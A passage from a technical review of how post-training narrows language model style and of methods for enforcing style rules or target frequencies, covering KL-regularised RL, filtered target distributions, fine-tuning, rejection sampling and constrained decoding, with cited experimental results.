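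A model that ignores such an instruction may still be able to identify the option that complies, or it may have lost that ability. To separate the two cases, Dierking and colleagues asked the models only which option matched a given principle. The models also got this wrong on most questions where steering had failed. The researchers then briefly fine-tuned Llama models that had lost nearly all ability to follow steering or match options to principles, training them on the matching task. The models then scored above 90% on both tasks with new questions and mostly kept their trained default. The matching questions closely resembled the steering prompts, which may account for some of the recovery.

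These experiments concerned values, and the training was more one-sided than any company's is likely to be. Commercial post-training includes many requests for different tones and formats, which probably preserves some of the model's range. If the result carries over to style, a model trained to write warmly could lose the ability to write bluntly, even when users ask for it. The remedy would carry over too, so its developer could keep the warm default and add exercises in which the model identifies which of two passages is blunt.

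*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) offers a more hopeful explanation of why AI prose is so uniform. People mostly ask chatbots for explanations, and explanatory prose uses more headings, lists and phrases like "in conclusion" than text in general does. On this view, a model correctly reproduces the explanatory prose in its training text, and each heading or numbered item it writes makes another more likely. A prompt that sets up a different context or prevents the first heading should therefore bring back other styles.

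Mahapatra's evidence is that four base models and their post-trained versions did not differ significantly in how far they departed from human rates on 24 style features. But the averages differed, often by a lot. In one pair, the average rose from 8 times the human rate before post-training to 105 times after it. Even this increase was not statistically significant, because a single feature, headings, accounted for most of it. A test that weak can't show that post-training has no effect. The highest rate of "delve into" came from a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, at 178 times the rate in the human text. This is some evidence against the theory that raters caused the rise of "delve", although the model's training text may already have included chatbots' writing.

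Mahapatra used only 15 prompts, all requests for essays, and didn't ask any model to write in a different style. Researchers could test this with Olmo 3's published versions by asking each one for the same dozen styles and seeing at which stage readers stop recognising the styles.

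## Training a model to obey a rule or match a frequency exactly

A company may want its model never to use an em dash, or to use em dashes exactly as often as people do. Anthropic and OpenAI have cut their models' em dash rates by more than 90%, but neither has shown that it can hold the rate at a chosen value. An exact method would also have to keep the rest of the model's writing from becoming less varied, as Olmo 3's did during post-training.

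### The ideal result for a rule

Suppose a program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it obeys the rule and 0 otherwise. Let $A$ be the share of the reference model's answers that already obey. Perfect obedience is not enough for success, because a model that replies "Yes." to every question would perfectly obey a rule against em dashes. Dymetman points out that without a KL penalty, such a model earns the same full reward as one that obeys the rule and still writes as well as before.

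A better target is the filtered model, which removes every answer that breaks the rule and rescales the rest:

$$\pi_{\text{filt}}(y) = \begin{cases} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/A & \text{if } y \text{ obeys the rule,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

No other distribution that always obeys is as close to the reference model. If $q$ always obeys, then $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) = A\,\pi_{\text{filt}}(y)$ for every answer $q$ can give, and so

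$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_{\text{filt}}) + \log\frac{1}{A}.$$

The last term is fixed, and the other is zero only when $q$ is the filtered model.

*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the benefit with two sentences about where people first grew potatoes. If the reference model is 100 times as likely to write "South America" as "Africa", and both sentences obey the rule, the filtered model keeps that ratio. Banning a punctuation mark this way would then leave the model's knowledge about potatoes unchanged.

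### How much pressure a rule needs

With a reward of 1 or 0, the tilted distribution multiplies the odds that an answer obeys the rule by $e^{1/\beta}$. If $\mu$ is the share that obeys after training, then

$$\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} = \frac{A}{1-A}\, e^{1/\beta}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{1}{\beta} = \log\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} + \log\frac{1-A}{A}.$$

The table gives the value of $1/\beta$ needed for four targets, starting from three different reference models.

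| Target compliance | Starting at 10% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.4 | 2.2 | 0 |
| 99% | 6.8 | 4.6 | 2.4 |
| 99.9% | 9.1 | 6.9 | 4.7 |
| 100% | no finite value | no finite value | no finite value |

Each tenfold cut in the remaining violations adds about 2.3 to the required pressure, and no finite pressure removes them all. The same $\beta$ also has different effects on different models. A target of 90% requires a $\beta$ of 0.23 for the weakest model in the table and 0.45 for the middle one, while the third already meets it. Dymetman therefore suggests that developers choose $\mu$, estimate $A$ from a batch of the reference model's answers, and calculate $\beta$ from the two.

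A compliance rate measured on small pieces of text, such as sentences, overstates how often whole answers comply. If each sentence independently follows a rule 99.9% of the time, only about 95% of 50-sentence answers will have no violations. For 99.9% of those answers to have none, each sentence would have to follow the rule 99.998% of the time.

At $\beta = 0.05$, which is within the usual range, the ideal solution for a model that starts out obeying the rule 10% of the time breaks it about once in 54 million answers. Few companies would care about so small a shortfall from 100%. The more serious problem is that training often doesn't reach the ideal solution.

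### Looking ahead at every token

The filtered model is a distribution over whole answers, but a language model has to produce answers one token at a time. Let $A(s)$ be the chance that the reference model, having written the text $s$, will go on to finish an answer that obeys the rule. The filtered model's probability for the next token $k$ is

$$\pi_{\text{filt}}(k \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(k \mid s)\,\frac{A(s,k)}{A(s)},$$

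where $A(s,k)$ is the same chance after adding $k$. To match it, a model must know at every token how likely the rest of the answer is to break the rule.

Some rules are easy to enforce exactly. If "Certainly" is one token and the rule forbids it only as the first word of an answer, a developer can remove it from the choices at the first step and rescale the probabilities of the other tokens, which gives exactly the filtered model. A rule against em dashes is harder because an em dash may come anywhere, and the shape of a sentence can make one likely several words in advance. To match the filtered model, the model would have to become less likely to start such sentences, and by the right amount.

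Kim and colleagues prove that for some rules no ordinary language model can match the filtered model. Their proof uses a model that writes a hard puzzle followed by a proposed solution, and a rule that accepts only correct solutions, which are quick to check. The filtered model never writes a puzzle that has no solution, so a language model that matched it could be used to tell quickly which puzzles have solutions. For the hardest puzzles of this kind, no quick method exists if P ≠ NP, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

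The theorem rules out a method that works for every rule, but it doesn't show that any style rule is impossible. Kim and colleagues doubt that a model can exactly match even a ban on a single word, though they have no proof.

### Obedience at the expense of variety

If a model can't match the ideal, training has to settle for an approximation. Dymetman compares two candidates in an example with five possible answers, three of which obey the rule. The first candidate obeys 93% of the time and gives the three good answers in their original proportions. The second obeys 98% of the time but gives one answer 88% of the time. Most people would consider the first much closer to the filtered model. But the training objective gives the second a higher score whenever $\beta$ is below about 0.064, because the five extra percentage points of obedience then outweigh the penalty for lost variety.

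He then trained a model small enough for him to calculate everything exactly. It writes three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, so there are 27 possible sequences. The rule requires the last token to equal the first, and nine sequences obey it. The reference model obeys the rule about 35% of the time. The trained model is handicapped because its choice of last token can depend only on the middle one. The table shows what it wrote after training at different pressures.

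| 1/β | Most common sequences |
|---|---|
| 2 | 000 (37%), with the rest spread over about 18 others |
| 5 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 10 | 000 (97%) |
| 20 | 000 (99.3%) |

At $1/\beta = 5$, three sequences account for 97% of the model's answers, and at $1/\beta = 10$, a single sequence does. The filtered model would give about half its probability to the six other sequences that obey the rule.

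The model lost those six sequences because it can't tell at the last step which token it began with. If it sometimes wrote 010 and sometimes 111, it would also sometimes write 011, which breaks the rule. To never break the rule, a model of this kind can use only one first token with each middle token, so it can write at most three of the nine sequences. If it writes 000, 111 and 222, it only has to copy the previous token.

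Dymetman also searched for the models of this kind that came closest to the filtered model. He measured distance as the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The model trained under strong pressure was at a distance of 0.67, and the closest one he found was at 0.37, so the objective led training away from better fits that the model could represent. But those fits don't obey the rule reliably. A model at a distance of 0.37 may break it in up to 37% of its answers. Another fit, which minimised the KL divergence from the filtered model, obeyed only 39% of the time, hardly more than the reference model. A developer whose model has this handicap can't get both obedience and variety.

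The further collapse from three sequences to one has a different cause. Among models that always obey and keep the reference model's proportions, the objective equals

$$J = 1 - \beta \log\frac{1}{s},$$

where $s$ is the share of the reference model's probability that falls on the sequences the model still writes. Writing 111 and 222 as well as 000 increases $s$, so the model with three sequences scores higher than the model with one at any $\beta$. Training must have become stuck. Dymetman found a similar failure after removing the handicap, so that the model could have matched the filtered model perfectly. Under strong pressure from the start it still collapsed, but it did so much less when he first trained it under moderate pressure. A developer may therefore do better by raising the pressure gradually.

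Unlike the toy model, large language models can take account of every earlier token, so the toy model can't show how much variety they would lose. But Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, found a similar collapse in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, when they trained it with a reward for very positive text and an ordinary KL penalty. Of 10,000 samples, 4,418 were the same text thanking readers for supporting journalism, and 3,560 were another text that began "Be the first to know."

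### Training towards the filtered model

The usual objective can't target the filtered model directly. It minimises the KL divergence from the trained model to the target, which is infinite if the target gives zero probability to anything the trained model might write. Every ordinary language model gives some probability to answers that break the rule, so the divergence would be infinite for all of them. Reversing the order of the two distributions makes the divergence finite, and training can then reduce it. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, shows that RLHF is a special case of choosing a target distribution and then training the model to match it.

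Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, used a family of measures that runs from one order of the KL divergence to the other, depending on a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. In effect, each answer receives the reward

$$\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{filt}}(y)}{\pi(y)}\right)^{1-\alpha} - 1,$$

with a cap of 10 to keep training stable. An answer that breaks the rule gets −1. The reward for an answer that obeys depends on how common it already is. At $\alpha = 0.25$, an answer that the model gives 16 times as often as the filtered model would gets about −0.88, hardly better than breaking the rule, and one that it gives a sixteenth as often gets +7. A model therefore gains little by repeating one safe answer. At $\alpha = 0.999$, both answers get almost exactly 0, so the reward depends only on obedience, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

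The researchers tested this on mathematical proofs, which a program called Lean checks for correctness. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 problems and tested it on 200 others. At $\alpha = 0.999$, it succeeded on the first attempt about as often as models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. At $\alpha = 0.25$, it succeeded less often on the first attempt but solved more problems within 256 attempts than any other model tested. A model trained with one of the ordinary methods did much better than the untrained model on the first attempt but solved fewer problems when both had 16 attempts. On one problem, it wrote the same proof all 16 times.

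A developer can choose $\alpha$ to set how much obedience to give up for variety, but the two still conflict. Kruszewski and colleagues note that weaker obedience does little harm when a model writes proofs, but could be more worrying when the rule is about the model's behaviour. They tested only one kind of task with one starting model, so it is unclear how well the method would work for a rule about style.

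### A rate across many answers

A frequency is harder to express as a reward. Suppose a company wants half its model's answers to open with a greeting. No single answer can be right or wrong by this standard. If each answer is scored separately and a greeting raises the score, it raises it by the same amount whether 10% or 90% of answers have one, so only the KL penalty stops the rate from rising to 100%.

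In the ideal solution, a fixed reward can still produce the right rate if its strength is exactly right. Moving a feature from 7.4% to 50% takes a $1/\beta$ of 2.53, which multiplies its odds by 12.5. But choosing that value requires knowing the starting rate. If the feature began at 5%, the same $1/\beta$ would raise it to only 40%. The starting rate also differs between prompts. The feature's rate would rise to 11% on a prompt where 1% of answers had it, and to 93% on one where half did. A developer who adjusted $1/\beta$ until the overall average was 50% might find few prompts with a rate near 50%.

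Khalifa and colleagues let developers state the desired averages directly. For features $f_1, f_2, \dots$, the distribution that has those averages and stays closest to the reference model has the form

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i f_i(y)\Big).$$

This is a tilted distribution whose strengths $\lambda_i$ are determined by the target averages. The researchers drew a large sample of answers from the reference model, weighted each by the exponential term, and adjusted the strengths until the weighted averages were close to the targets. They then trained a second model to match this distribution. Each answer's weight in training depended on its probability under the target distribution compared with how often the second model already produced it, so overproduced answers counted for less.

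The researchers' main test used a version of GPT-2 that wrote short Wikipedia-style biographies. Only 7.4% of the biographies were about women, and the researchers set a target of 50%. In a separate experiment, they set targets for four professions at once.

| Biographies about | Target | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 50% | 7.4% | about 36% |
| Science | 40% | 1.5% | about 20% |
| Art | 40% | about 10% | 31.6% |
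| Business | 10% | 10.9% | 10.2% |
| Sports | 10% | 19.5% | 11.9% |

All the rates moved in the right direction, and the two that had to stay low came close to their targets. The three that had to rise a long way fell short. Biographies of scientists started at the lowest rate and missed their target by the most, perhaps because they were so rare at first that training included few examples to learn from.

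Part of the shortfall may simply come from the tolerance the researchers allowed. They stopped adjusting the strengths once the squared error was below 0.01, which for a single feature allows an error of up to ten percentage points. The distribution they trained towards may therefore have contained as few as 40% women, and a result of 36% is fairly close to that. The tolerance can't explain the result for science, which missed by 20 points.

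In four further experiments, the researchers combined a frequency with a rule. Every biography had to be about someone in one profession, and half had to be about women. Compliance with the rule ranged from 74.7% for science to 92.9% for sports, while the share of women ranged from 28.8% to 37.7%. GPT-2 is a small model by current standards, and a larger one might get closer.

### Learning a frequency from examples

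Supervised fine-tuning is better suited to matching frequencies, because it trains a model to copy the rates in its examples. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* tested this by measuring how often two independent answers to the same question agree. The *collision ratio* is the model's rate of agreement divided by people's. A ratio of 2 means the model's answers agree twice as often as people's, and a ratio below 1 means they are more varied than people's.

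The researchers fine-tuned four small models from Google and Alibaba on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked a question with a fixed list of answers. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 examples, all four had medians within 10% of the human level on every survey.

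Fine-tuning on fewer examples could make the match worse. One model started close to the human level, but its ratio on an American survey rose to 2.22 early in the process before falling. A company that fine-tunes on a few hundred examples could therefore lose variety that a larger set would have preserved.

A second experiment used people's solutions to programming problems and measured how similar pairs of programs were in structure. Google's Gemma models began with too little variety and Alibaba's Qwen models with too much, with median ratios from 0.74 to 1.64. Fine-tuning moved the ratios of all four models towards 1. The same SFT loss corrected both kinds of error, which neither a reward for variety nor a penalty on it could have done.

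However, a model can match the overall variety of answers without matching each answer's frequency. If 70% of people answer yes and 30% answer no, a model with those percentages reversed still has a collision ratio of exactly 1. The medians can also conceal large errors on individual questions.

The paper proves that the model's chance of a collision differs from the human one by at most the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model. A standard inequality used in that proof gives a similar limit for the rate of any feature that an answer either has or lacks:

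$$|\text{model's rate} - \text{human rate}| \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{human}} \,\|\, \pi)}.$$

Guaranteeing an error of at most one percentage point would require a divergence of 0.0002 or less. That is very small for a distribution over answers of several hundred tokens, where small errors at each token add up. The actual error for a given feature may be much smaller than the limit, but a developer has to measure it to find out.

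The examples are only a sample, so a feature's frequency in them can differ from its true rate. If the true rate is 50%, the share among 3,000 answers will typically be off by about 0.9 percentage points. SFT can therefore copy the frequency of a common habit fairly well from a collection of this size, but the collection gives only a very rough estimate of how often a rare habit should appear.

### Redrawing answers

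Redrawing every answer that fails an error-free check reproduces the filtered model exactly. It takes an average of $1/A$ drafts per delivered answer, where $A$ is the share of drafts that pass. In a test by Kim and colleagues, 30-token texts from Gemma-2B, a small Google model, had to include the word "amazing". Only 0.23% did, so redrawing would take about 435 drafts on average for each delivered text.

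When a rule applies to every sentence, a longer answer takes more drafts to get right. If each sentence independently has a 90% chance of obeying the rule, a one-sentence answer takes 1.1 drafts on average, but a 50-sentence answer takes about 194. The software also can't show users an answer while the model is still writing it, because a violation may come at the end.

Redrawing can also set a frequency. If 7.4% of a model's biographies are about women, the software could keep all of those and a random 8% of those about men. Half the delivered biographies would then be about women, compared with only about 36% from Khalifa and colleagues' trained model. The software would need about 6.8 drafts for each biography it delivered.

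Controlling counts, such as the number of em dashes, takes more computation. Suppose a model's answers average ten dashes, with counts that follow a Poisson distribution, and the company wants an average of five. The software can keep an answer with $n$ dashes with probability $(1/2)^n$. The kept answers then follow a Poisson distribution with an average of exactly five, but each one takes about 148 drafts. Real counts probably vary more than a Poisson distribution predicts, so more drafts would have few dashes and fewer drafts would be needed.

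To raise the average number of dashes, the software must favour answers with more of them. Standard rejection sampling has to scale its acceptance probabilities so that none exceeds 1, which is impossible if the number of dashes has no limit. *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs* (Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2021) solves this by choosing a scale and always accepting answers whose probability would go above 1. The result is slightly wrong, but the method estimates the error, and a stricter scale reduces it but requires more drafts. In a purely numerical test, the method raised the mean of a Poisson distribution from 10 to 11. With one draft in four accepted, less than 0.01% of the probability was in the wrong place.

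### Blocking tokens

Constrained decoding enforces a rule while the model writes. At each step, the software removes the tokens that would break the rule, rescales the remaining probabilities and samples the next token from them. A ban on em dashes holds in every answer without extra drafts, as long as the software recognises every token that contains one.

Constrained decoding obeys the rule exactly but doesn't reproduce the filtered model, because it doesn't look ahead. Suppose a model begins half its answers with a kind of sentence that leads to an em dash 90% of the time, and the other half with a kind that does so 10% of the time. The filtered model would use the first opening in only 10% of its answers, but constrained decoding still uses it in half. Where the model would have written the dash, constrained decoding forces a continuation to which the model gave a low probability, and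 the sentence may read badly.

The same distortion can affect what a text says. Kim and colleagues give the example of a ban on the word "malaria". A model might begin a sentence about more mosquitoes raising the risk of a disease, and then be unable to use the obvious word. The filtered model would seldom begin that sentence. A rule that requires a word causes a different distortion. If the software prevents the model from finishing until the word appears, nothing makes the model use it soon, so the model tends to write longer texts.

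Paech and colleagues' sampler for removing stock phrases has a milder form of this problem, because it leaves the text before each phrase unchanged.

### Training first, then redrawing

Kim and colleagues combine training with redrawing, so that the check guarantees the rule and the training reduces the number of drafts. They first train a model to approximate the filtered model, then discard any of its answers that break the rule. Let $\pi$ be the trained model, $A'$ its compliance, and $\pi'$ the distribution of the answers that survive the check. Then

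$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{filt}} \,\|\, \pi) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{filt}} \,\|\, \pi') + \log\frac{1}{A'}.$$

The first term on the right measures how far the delivered answers are from the ideal, and the second rises with the number of drafts. Neither term can be negative, so training that reduces the left side puts a tighter limit on both.

For the texts with "amazing", training raised compliance from 0.23% to 41.6%. The average number of drafts needed to get a compliant text fell from 435 to 2.4, and the delivered texts stayed close to those of the filtered model. In a second test, which required stories with a sad opening to end happily, compliance rose from 0.5% to 30.6%.

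The researchers also tried a prompt that asked for the word "amazing", again discarding the texts without it. This needed no training and greatly raised compliance, but it changed the texts more. The prompted model tended to put the word near the beginning, whereas the filtered model spread it fairly evenly throughout. The prompted texts also resembled one another more, with an average similarity of 0.49, compared with 0.37 for both the filtered and trained models. Kim and colleagues got the best results by using the prompt only at the start of training, when it supplied enough successful examples to learn from.

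The guarantee covers only what the program checks. For the happy endings, the researchers had another model score how positive the last sentence was, and accepted any story that scored above 0.98. Every story they delivered passed that test, but a reader might still find some of the endings sad.
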